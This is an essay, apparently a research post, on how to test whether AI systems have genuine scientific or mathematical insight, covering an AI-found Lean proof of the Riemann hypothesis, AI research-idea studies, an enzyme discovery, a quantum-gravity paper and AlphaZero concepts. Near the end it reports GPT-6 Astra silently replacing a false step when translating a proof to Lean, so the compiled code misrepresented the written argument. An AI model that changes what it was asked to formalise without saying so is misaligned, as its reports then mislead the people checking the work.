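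An analysis by volunteers also seems to support this reading, since it found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the original code and the rest builds the tools it needs, including a lot of established theory. But Mathlib lacks much of modern number theory, so a complete Lean proof that used this theory would have had to build it first, whereas a paper would have cited it. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also relies on decades of other people's theory, and mathematicians still regard it as highly original.

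Maps of the fields that the proof uses are not much better evidence. Zador generated his map automatically from text and Lean code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, another interactive map, sorts the files by field using a program whose labels match a language model's only about half the time. Even an accurate map would show only how broad the proof is. A proof can combine many fields in routine ways, or depend on one surprising link between two fields.

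Deep Blue is also a weak comparison because it had a quick way to score each chess position, which let it examine about 200 million a second. Nobody has a formula that scores half a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean can check whether a completed lemma is correct, but not whether the lemma will help. Claude or Alpöge therefore had to judge which unfinished ideas were promising, and good judgement of that kind is a large part of what people mean by insight. The mathematician Frank Calegari defended Alpöge by comparing him to someone who finds the right volume in a library of every possible book. Nearly every book in such a library is nonsense, so finding the right one is about as hard as writing it.

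The case for a new connection rests mainly on the substitute for repeated zeros. In more than 50 years, no one had made Stepanov's method work for the ordinary primes. If a chain of theta lifts can replace the repeated zeros, it connects two bodies of mathematics in a way that might well meet Tao's second condition. Other parts of the connection are less new than they look. For example, Rubinstein's explanation links the primes to theta functions, but Riemann used a theta function in his 1859 paper to prove the mirror symmetry of the zeros. Specialists still need to search the literature for earlier attempts to use chains of lifts this way.

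The idea may have other uses. On 29 November, the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to two important classes of Dedekind zeta functions, which are versions of the zeta function for larger number systems. An independent check confirmed that Axiom Math's code compiles, but the code assumes three outside theorems as axioms, and nobody had yet confirmed that it states them correctly.

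The proof seems most likely to be a new connection supported by a great deal of known theory. This description is tentative because it relies on Alpöge's summary and on expositions that AI systems helped to write. Researchers could test it by giving the toy setting to a model whose training ended before 20 November, without internet access, and recording how many hints it needs before it proposes the chain.

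### Masullo's separate draft

People failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, which suggests that S(n, t), the chance that n experts succeed in time t, was very low. A recent 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI, could change that estimate. Conrad had been reading it for months. Torres reports that the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted it on the day of Alpöge's announcement, a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo says the draft is incomplete and far from ready.

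Masullo currently has no proof, and his approach is separate from Alpöge's. If he can repair the draft without borrowing from the new proof, one person working without AI will have come close to the same theorem at about the same time. It would then be easier to explain Claude's success by its speed and its broad knowledge of existing theory. If the problems can't be fixed, the draft will be another failed attempt, which would slightly strengthen the case that the proof needed an unusually good idea.

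## Can novel insight be tested in the empirical sciences?

Biologists and physicists have nothing like Lean, which can quickly check a formalized mathematical proof. To find out whether a new idea is right, someone has to run an experiment, which can take months, and one result seldom settles the matter.

It is also harder to tell whether an idea is new. Mathematicians publish most of what they prove, but a lot of laboratory knowledge stays in notebooks, drafts and conversations between groups. Scientists often don't publish failures, so an idea may be missing from the literature only because several people tried it and it didn't work.

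In Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a physicist also distinguishes a prediction, made before anyone has the result, from a postdiction, which explains a result already known. Albert Einstein's figure for how far the Sun bends starlight was a prediction, while his calculation of Mercury's orbit was a postdiction. A postdiction can be impressive, but whoever makes it knows what answer to aim for.

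### Ideas that sound new until someone tries them

The easiest way to test a research idea is to ask experts to judge it. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers to write one idea each for a new way of prompting language models. An AI agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same seven topics, following the same instructions and template. A language model then put all the proposals into one style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing which were written by humans. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility and slightly higher overall, but chance could explain both differences.

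The human writers did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43 per cent of their past ideas. The agent produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. Across all topics, it submitted the 49 it ranked highest out of roughly 1,400 distinct ideas. This selection may not have helped it much, because its rankings agreed with the experts' scores only 53.3 per cent of the time on a test where guessing would score 50 per cent. The experts barely agreed with one another either, at 56.1 per cent on a similar test.

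In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested what happened when people carried out the ideas. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

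| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The novelty score fell by 1.049 points for AI ideas and by 0.010 for human ones. Scores for AI ideas fell significantly more on all four measures and ended up below those for human ideas on each. With only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead but not that they were worse.

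Reviewers of the original proposals often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and small or absent improvements. Some AI proposals were also too ambitious to complete in three months. Six proposals included studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

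The drop in novelty scores is odd, since trying an idea doesn't make it any less new. Reviewers' novelty scores may partly reflect their general opinion of a project. Novelty and overall scores had a correlation of 0.725 in the first study, so disappointing results may have lowered the novelty scores too. A working version may also make it easier to see how close a method is to existing ones. Either way, a high novelty rating for an untested proposal is weak evidence of insight, because it mainly shows that the idea sounds unfamiliar. Carrying out ideas before judging them is a better test, but it takes a lot of labor. These 43 small projects took about 4,400 hours, and most laboratory work is much more laborious than prompting experiments.

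Both studies used ideas from a model released in June 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) is more recent, but it compares the whole range of ideas that language models propose with the range in published papers. That comparison can't show whether newer models' ideas hold up better when people try them.

### Agents with an unpublished research question

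Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had newer models run the experiments as well. They gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then had authors of that paper grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

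They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given unfamiliar data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, separate computing resources for experiments and full web access.

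The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the researchers scored the two resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, though they found a few minor findings interesting.

The agents' starting ideas were reasonable, and both authors said they resembled their own first approaches, but the agents tested them poorly. Each agent began with its most ambitious hypothesis, tried it on a small or artificial dataset, saw no effect and dropped it. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A weak experiment can easily make a true hypothesis look false, whereas Lean will never disprove a true lemma. If an experiment detects a real effect only 30 per cent of the time, a researcher who gives up on each idea after one failure will discard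 70 per cent of their correct ideas. Knowing which failures to ignore is therefore a large part of having a good idea in an empirical science.

The agents also had plenty of warning. They had other AI systems review their drafts, and the copies of themselves that they used as reviewers never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half their model credit unspent.

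Two questions are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures are less likely to be a quirk of one model. Stronger models have come out since, and the team plans to test some of them.

### The gene-transfer hypothesis

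In February 2025, Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. One of its best-known results concerned fragments of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells. The same fragments turn up in quite different species, which was puzzling because a shell needs a tail to enter a cell, and each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria. After years of work, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had found that the shells can pick up tails from many different viruses, but they had not published this explanation.

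The researchers gave the co-scientist the question, which they had already answered in unpublished work. Within two days it returned five hypotheses, with theirs at the top. The system could not simply have looked up the answer, so this is much better evidence than a reviewer's novelty score.

But the input contained most of the idea. The researchers supplied the puzzle, including the fact that the same fragments occur in different species. They also supplied their 2023 paper, which showed that the fragments take tails from viruses. They thought then that a fragment could use only the tails of a virus infecting the same cell. The remaining step was to drop that restriction and see that tails from elsewhere would explain the spread. Penadés told New Scientist that everything needed had already been published, in separate pieces.

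The restriction had held back people who knew the subject well, so dropping it may have been a real insight. But the system may never have noticed the restriction, in which case it had nothing to overcome. A single success can't distinguish these possibilities. A better test would give biologists from another field the same question and the 2023 paper, then count how many suggest tails from outside the cell.

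### Anthropic's enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a previously unknown enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). The agents were looking for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, collected more than 200,000 possible examples and narrowed them to about 20. An agent noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences beside one of the genes, in a virus that infects bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

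Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that a 2021 paper on one virus's genome had already identified the enzyme and suggested that an RNA molecule went with it, but had not described the repeats or a neighbouring gene that Anthropic thinks is part of the system.

In a further experiment, Anthropic gave seven of its models the relevant DNA and asked them to describe the system. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models found the repeats in at least 90 per cent of attempts. When the same data came in files with analysis tools, one model found them in only 32 per cent of attempts, often failing because it never read a long enough stretch to see more than one repeat. Spotting the pattern was therefore easy for a good model that looked directly at the right piece of DNA. The harder part was choosing that piece from 200,000 candidates, which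 a large number of agents can do by working through them quickly. The discovery therefore looks more like a result of speed and numbers than an idea that people could not have had.

The discovery's importance is still unclear. Anthropic's laboratory confirmed that the repeats produce small RNA molecules in bacteria, but Perfil reports that the laboratory had not shown that the supposed enzyme acts as an enzyme, and nobody knows what the system does. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* quotes Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, calling the repeats "genuinely intriguing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but might be a new gene-editing mechanism.

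Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. Zimmer reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his group had known about the repeats for more than a year. The group had not published this, but it had used Claude throughout. Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the systems. His group had also told Claude about its analysis of the same public dataset from 2022 that Anthropic used to support its finding.

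Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre says he can't be sure that his work played a part, and that coincidences happen when everyone in a field does similar things. But he doubts that the agents could have found such rare systems so quickly unaided, because the RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequence. Anthropic's experiment with the seven models is some evidence that they could, but only if none of those models had learned from his drafts.

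Anthropic could largely settle the question by rerunning the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group found the repeats. If that model finds them from the same prompts, private drafts are not needed to explain the result. Anthropic could also publish the original prompts, which its report did not include.

Even if nothing leaked, the system was not new to science in the way the announcement suggested. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told Zimmer that many people in the field knew about these systems and that he had discussed them with Mestre for years. A search of published papers would not have revealed that knowledge. In Boden's terms, the finding could be P-creative (new to Claude), but it was not H-creative (new in history).

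### A candidate theory of quantum gravity

On 25 November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a paper proposing a way to combine gravity with quantum mechanics. He listed Stanford University as his affiliation and also works for OpenAI, which supplied the computing. He had worked on it for several months with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026).

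Standard attempts to treat gravity like the other forces produce infinite answers that physicists cannot remove by their usual methods. Chandrasekaran starts from light cones, the surfaces that light follows outwards from a point or inwards to one. According to *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), he first solves some of the equations of general relativity in their non-quantum form. This leaves a smaller set of independent quantities, which he then turns into quantum ones. He reports a finite answer for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, where the usual approximation gives an infinite one.

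He also recovers Einstein's equations at low energies and the accepted formula for a black hole's entropy, which is proportional to its surface area. РБК-Україна's *400 млн токенів GPT-6* adds that a smaller correction to the entropy matches one the physicist Ashoke Sen had calculated by a different method. These are all postdictions. Any serious candidate has to reproduce the first two, so doing so gives this theory little support. Matching Sen's correction is a more demanding check, but his result was already public, so Chandrasekaran and the model could have known what to aim for.

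Physicists' first reactions were mostly hostile. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports that Jonathan Oppenheim thinks the paper does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems. Peter Woit of Columbia University dismissed it as worthless and as publicity for OpenAI. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer objected that it contains no testable hypothesis and overlaps with ideas others had already made public. Nirmalya Kajuri was more impressed by the amount of work in it, which he thought would have taken years before AI.

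A critic quoted in *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* makes a more specific criticism. A basic principle of general relativity is that physical laws do not depend on the coordinates used to describe space and time. The critic says the paper takes this principle as an axiom and never shows that a consistent theory can satisfy it along with the other requirements. If that is right, the finite answers may not belong to any consistent theory.

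These were comments made within days, not full reviews. But the objections are mainly about assumptions, and good calculation can't make up for a bad assumption. Astra is good at calculation. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished problems, each of which would take a world-class expert nearly a day. Astra solved 49, for less than $3 each on average. The physicists marked several of its answers wrong before discovering that the mistakes were in their own solutions. But the problems tested known methods, and Astra didn't choose them.

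Chandrasekaran has described a similar division of labour in his research with AI. The scientist chooses the question and the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while the agents calculate, explore alternatives and check arguments. If he worked that way here, the central idea is probably his, and neither success nor failure would provide much evidence about Astra's insight.

Experiments are unlikely to help soon. The theory covers only space without matter, and РБК-Україна reports that researchers do not yet know whether it predicts anything measurable. Physicists expect strong quantum effects of gravity at distances of around 10<sup>−35</sup> metres, roughly 15 orders of magnitude smaller than the best particle collider can probe.

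### A test with sealed predictions

The gene-transfer case came close to a good test because the answer existed but only one group had it. Researchers could turn this into a regular procedure:

1. Independent laboratories supply experiments that they have finished but not published, including ones where nothing happened. An organiser draws a sample at random, so that nobody can pick questions that suit an AI system.
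2. The laboratories keep the results out of commercial AI services from the start, and write down which facts and papers a solver will receive.
3. The AI system gets one attempt at each question. It gives probabilities for the possible outcomes and explains the mechanism it expects.
4. Experts who have not seen the results do the same with the same material.
5. The organiser seals both sets of predictions before the laboratories reveal anything.

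Using finished experiments removes most of the delay because the laboratory work is already done. The second condition may be the hardest to meet. Shipman says his group, too, has relied heavily on Anthropic's tools, and many laboratories would have to start again with new experiments.

The experts' forecasts show which results were surprising. Kirgis and colleagues collected them from 12 collaborators before running their experiments. Nine of the 11 who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, which didn't happen. The median forecast gave the papers only a 30 per cent chance of a weak acceptance or better. Without these forecasts, people could easily say afterwards that both outcomes had been obvious.

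The scoring has to reward predicting which experiments will give surprising results, because a system could otherwise do well by always betting against the experts. One suitable rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose that experts give an unusual result a 10 per cent chance in each of 100 experiments, and it happens in ten. Their average score is 0.09. A system that gives it a 90 per cent chance every time scores 0.73. A system that gives it a 90 per cent chance in the ten experiments where it happens and 5 per cent in the others scores about 0.003, so it can clearly predict something that the experts can't.

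Even then, the system might have the right answer for the wrong reason. The organiser could check this with a follow-up experiment where the system's explanation and the experts' favourite one predict different results. In the gene-transfer case, someone could mix tailless shells with tails from a virus that infects another species. If the tails can come from outside the cell, some of the shells should then be able to enter that species.

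Outside laboratories already test some AI work. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how Claude designed proteins that attach to chosen targets. The prompt contained general knowledge of how to run such a project, but no specific binding site or protein sequence. Two external laboratories tested the proteins, although The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that Anthropic reported the results itself. A protein either binds or it doesn't, so this is a fair test of whether a design works. It is a weaker test of insight, because specialised programs could already produce working designs for many targets from a few dozen tries, and Claude supplied the expertise and labour to run them.

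Sealed predictions also don't test how well an AI system chooses questions, since the laboratories have already decided what to study. To test that, AI systems and scientists could each propose experiments, and laboratories could run a random mix of them without knowing who proposed which, as Si and colleagues did with prompting methods. In biology, each project might take a year instead of 100 hours, so a trial of the same size would need a budget closer to a research institute's than a benchmark's.

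## Can people recognise an insight beyond their own?

Most of the tests so far rely on a person to decide whether an idea is new or deep. First Proof's referees, the reviewers of AI-written research proposals and the mathematicians who assessed the unit distance proof all had to understand an idea before they could credit it. That works for ideas near the judges' own level. But a quality superintelligence would have ideas far above that level, and judges might mistake the best of them for errors, in which case the tests would miss the insights people most need to detect.

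### Ideas that people would reject

Yudkowsky's (2015) Arbital article *Cognitive uncontainability* calls a mind cognitively uncontainable if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their own minds. For example, a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do in a game, but knows it won't physically knock the board over. The program is therefore uncontainable in chess but containable in the wider world. The article also gives the usual reason why a cleverer mind is hard to predict, which is that anyone who could foresee every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play equally well by making those moves.

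Yampolskiy treats uncontainability as another name for unpredictability, but a system can be hard to predict without being clever. Arbital points out that a less capable system may surprise people simply because it searches among options they find hard to picture. The evolved circuit that turned out to be a radio receiver probably surprised its designers in this way. A test that rewarded surprise would therefore give high scores to some systems with no insight.

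A judge faces a harder problem when an agent is strongly uncontainable, meaning that it can use facts people don't know in plans they wouldn't recognise as good even when they saw them. LessWrong's *strong uncontainability* gives the example of asking someone in the tenth century how to cool a house. That person might suggest diverting a stream through the living room. If they saw the blueprint of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or how electricity can drive a motor.

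The case for expecting more surprises of this kind is mostly historical. People in the tenth century had the same brains as people in the twentieth but couldn't anticipate their discoveries, and there is little reason to think that ours is the first generation to know all the true laws of nature. But people understand some domains well enough to set firm limits. For example, no agent, however clever, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals.

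The air conditioner example shows the effect of missing knowledge rather than missing intelligence. A bright person from the tenth century could learn the physics in a few months and would then understand why the machine works. The more worrying possibility is an idea that people couldn't understand even after an explanation, just as a chimpanzee couldn't understand an air conditioner. LessWrong lists the existence of such ideas as an open question, and David Deutsch would say that there are none.

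But people can often check whether an idea works even when they can't tell why. Someone who rejected the blueprint would still notice the room getting cooler. In games and mathematics, checking takes little effort.

### What players learned from superhuman programs

In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Move 37 of the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it. If that estimate was right, a group of 10,000 strong players would probably have included someone who chose the move, so people could think of it, but hardly anyone would have thought it best.

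Experts can also recognise strong play but misjudge where it came from. Deep Blue played the second game of its 1997 match against Kasparov so well that he accused IBM's team of cheating, and he maintained the accusation for nearly 20 years, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. The same article quotes the Go champion Ke Jie, who concluded after losing 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017 that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

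The game records suggest that he was too harsh. Researchers had a program similar to AlphaGo's successor replay human matches from the past 300 years, and its choices matched the players' moves more often in more recent games, so players were already moving towards the machine's style long before it existed. Some of its apparent insight may therefore have been a matter of speed, since people might have reached the same ideas after a few more centuries of play. Chess provides similar evidence. AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many familiar human concepts inside its neural network.

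Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not have. AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. For each position the network computes long lists of numbers, and Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. Their method had four steps:

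1. They collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Such positions should depend on ideas that AlphaZero learned late in its training.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines from its search. They then calculated the simplest direction along which the chosen line scored at least as high as the worse ones at every step.
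3. They tested whether each candidate concept was teachable. A much earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the same moves as the final one, trained on example positions and then tried new ones. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
4. They tested novelty with 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. A concept passed if the network's patterns for AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than the patterns for human games did. This removed another 27.1 per cent of those that were left.

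Fewer than 2 per cent of the candidate concepts passed both filters. Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of the concepts that passed to four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player looked for the best move in 12 or 16 positions, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and then tried the same number of new positions based on the same concepts.

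All four grandmasters scored higher after the lesson. One rose from 0 to 42 per cent, and the others from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44, the last a gain of only one puzzle. Together, these percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. There was no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions, so some of the gain may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle or from easier puzzles in the last round. The peer-reviewed paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), claims only that the results "suggest an improvement".

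In one example, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero preferred to move it further forward, provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then bring the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Although this detour appears to waste time, the pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, so White could give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. The same sacrifice loses without the detour. Chess players already knew both the detour and the sacrifice, but using the first to prepare the second may have been new. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before seeing AlphaZero's calculations, and two of four new ones afterwards.

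In the last round, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players were following familiar principles, such as keeping the king safe. This is a bad sign for any test that relies on expert opinion, because the players rejected a better idea that they had noticed and had just had lessons on.

The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's strength comes from ideas nobody could learn, because the teachability filter would have removed them. It does suggest that some superhuman ideas are only slightly beyond what people already know, and that the best players can learn a few of them from a handful of examples.

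Other Go players have had much longer to learn. *Computers and chess masters*, which summarises several studies, reports that a measure of the quality of individual moves was fairly stable until a free engine based on the new methods appeared in early 2017. The measure then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Korean players who were in the army without access to the engine did not improve significantly, so the engine was probably the cause. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) found that better decisions went together with more novel ones after the engines arrived.

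Shin and colleagues argue that the engines encouraged people to innovate, but players who simply memorised a machine's unusual moves would also look more novel and play better. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had only a modest, short-lived effect on opening moves. But his measures concentrate on the first two moves, so they would miss new ideas in the middle of a game. The evidence fits a mixture of copying and learning. Either way, people took in much of what they could within about two years, helped by an engine they could consult about any position as often as they liked.

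### What a Lean certificate leaves out

Lean does for a proof roughly what winning does for a move, since it can show that a proof works before anyone understands it. How much a particular certificate shows depends on Kevin Buzzard's four questions, the ones that the Riemann proof had to pass, which Torres summarises:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that mathematicians have in mind?
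2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step?

Software can largely settle the last three questions, but the first needs someone who knows the subject, unless other people wrote the formal statement beforehand, as they had for the Riemann hypothesis. When Buzzard posted the questions in November 2026, there were many October results from OpenAI for which nobody had run the tests for the last two.

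Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a real case of the problem raised by the fourth question. A bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 allowed a short, false proof of the theorem to be marked as correct. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, and independently written checkers, like those used on the Riemann proof, offer some protection against similar ones.

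A proof can pass all four checks and contain no new mathematics. In 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with about 30,300 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s. Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

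The certificate may not even apply to the proof that people read. An AI system translating a written proof into Lean is usually trying to produce code that Lean accepts, and changing the argument may be the easiest way to do that. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with school algebra. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. Astra returned a Lean proof that compiled, but it had replaced the false factorisation with the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that the Lean version had compiled might conclude that the written proof was right.

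They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. One step limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives, which measure how quickly it changes, using derivatives of another function. The written proof needs m + 4 derivatives of that other function, and the closest Lean version needs m + 5. The two versions also add up different series to derive the limit. In another step, which limits an effect of the fluid's pressure, both the limit and the argument for it differ.

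Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. The extra derivative is a small change, and it is always available because the functions in that step are smooth. But the differences matter to mathematicians who study the paper to find the key idea. They are reading an argument that no computer has checked, and the argument that Lean did check may work for somewhat different reasons.

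Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general method can guarantee a faithful translation, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This worst-case result doesn't rule out good translations of particular papers. The problem didn't arise at first for the Riemann proof, because it had no written version. AI systems have since helped to write explanations of it, so readers now face the reverse problem, because an explanation can be clear and convincing without describing what the code does.

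### Does an unread proof contain insight?

On 20 November 2026, Terence Tao ordered that day's three AI-assisted results by how digested they were. Digesting a correct proof means turning it into ideas that people understand and can reuse. He put the proof of blowup for the Euler equations first because people could read it. The Navier–Stokes proof was readable but incomplete, and the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis existed only in Lean.

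Understanding a proof is different from being certain that it is correct. The Riemann proof passed independent checks within a day, whereas Hindustan Times reported at the time that nobody outside the team had checked the more readable Navier–Stokes paper. For most of history, people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so understanding and certainty came together.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that something essential is lost when a proof is verified but not understood. They say that mathematicians have traditionally been able to grasp a proof's ideas and pass them on. A proof also lets readers check a theorem for themselves, without trusting anyone. Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because the proof checker Lean accepted 17 million lines is relying on testimony, much like someone who believes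 it because an expert said so.

Their view is close to that of the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes him and supports the point with an example from Bessis's own career. Bessis considers one theorem in an unpublished paper his second-best result, although it was easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. One of those definitions later helped him settle a well-known conjecture, which made his reputation, and other people used the new language in a 700-page book. If he is right about where the difficulty lies, a list of proved theorems is a poor record of the best thinking in mathematics.

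Levent Alpöge takes the opposite view of his own proof. In the note that thezvi reproduces, he writes that "an astounding amount of mathematics is present in the argument". On this view, the ideas are already in the code, whether or not anyone has read it. Many mathematicians seem to be acting on the same assumption, since Understanding AI expected them to spend months searching the proof for insights.

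Much of this dispute comes from using "insight" in two ways. De Toffoli and Duede mean something that people gain from a proof, and by that standard an unread proof has given them none. Judging an AI system requires knowing whether the system had an idea that made the problem tractable. It could have had one even if nobody ever learns what it was, just as move 37 was strong before anyone could explain it. Until someone understands the proof, though, an observer can't tell whether it contains such an idea or thousands of routine steps. Even if the triumph is empty for mathematics, as the philosophers argue, they could be wrong to treat it as no evidence about the machine.

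Human proofs can be hard to follow too. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), the Fields medallist Peter Scholze wrote down a proof in 2019 that was so convoluted he didn't think he could rebuild it in his head, and he wasn't sure it was correct. He asked Buzzard whether it could be formalised in Lean. A team led by Johan Commelin then verified the proof with only minor corrections. According to slides from the developers of Lean (2026), the team also simplified it without fully understanding it. Nobody concludes from this that Scholze had no insight, but he could explain what he was trying to do and why he expected it to work. Nobody has yet done that for much of the Riemann proof.

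### Measuring insight by digestion

The easiest thing to measure is how much a proof shrinks. Anthropic's 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof is less than 1/220 the length of the original. But that ratio depends as much on how wasteful the first version was as on the idea behind the shorter one. If Claude had first written a tidy million lines, the same final proof would have been about 1/13 the length.

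The final length is more informative. A short proof that relies only on well-known results, such as the cycle double cover proof, leaves little room for thousands of routine steps, so much of the difficulty must have been in finding it. A fair count for the Riemann proof would leave out the established theory that the code had to build first.

Shortening a proof used to be a sign that people had understood it, but Commelin's team shortened one without fully understanding it, and Claude did much of the work of shortening the Riemann proof. To show that they understood a proof, someone would have to explain to a colleague, without looking at the file, why the theorem is true.

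Reuse is a better measure because it is hard to fake. Within weeks, people used the unit distance idea against another of Erdős's conjectures. This shows that the idea works outside its original problem and that people have understood it. But reuse can be slow to appear. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof to take years. A deep idea could also go unused simply because few people are qualified to read it.

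Schut and colleagues' work suggests a faster version. Their student network trained on a small set of examples for 50 rounds and reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play. This gives a rough estimate of how much search an idea saves. The ratio of 200 to 2,000 isn't exact, because the two kinds of round differ in size.

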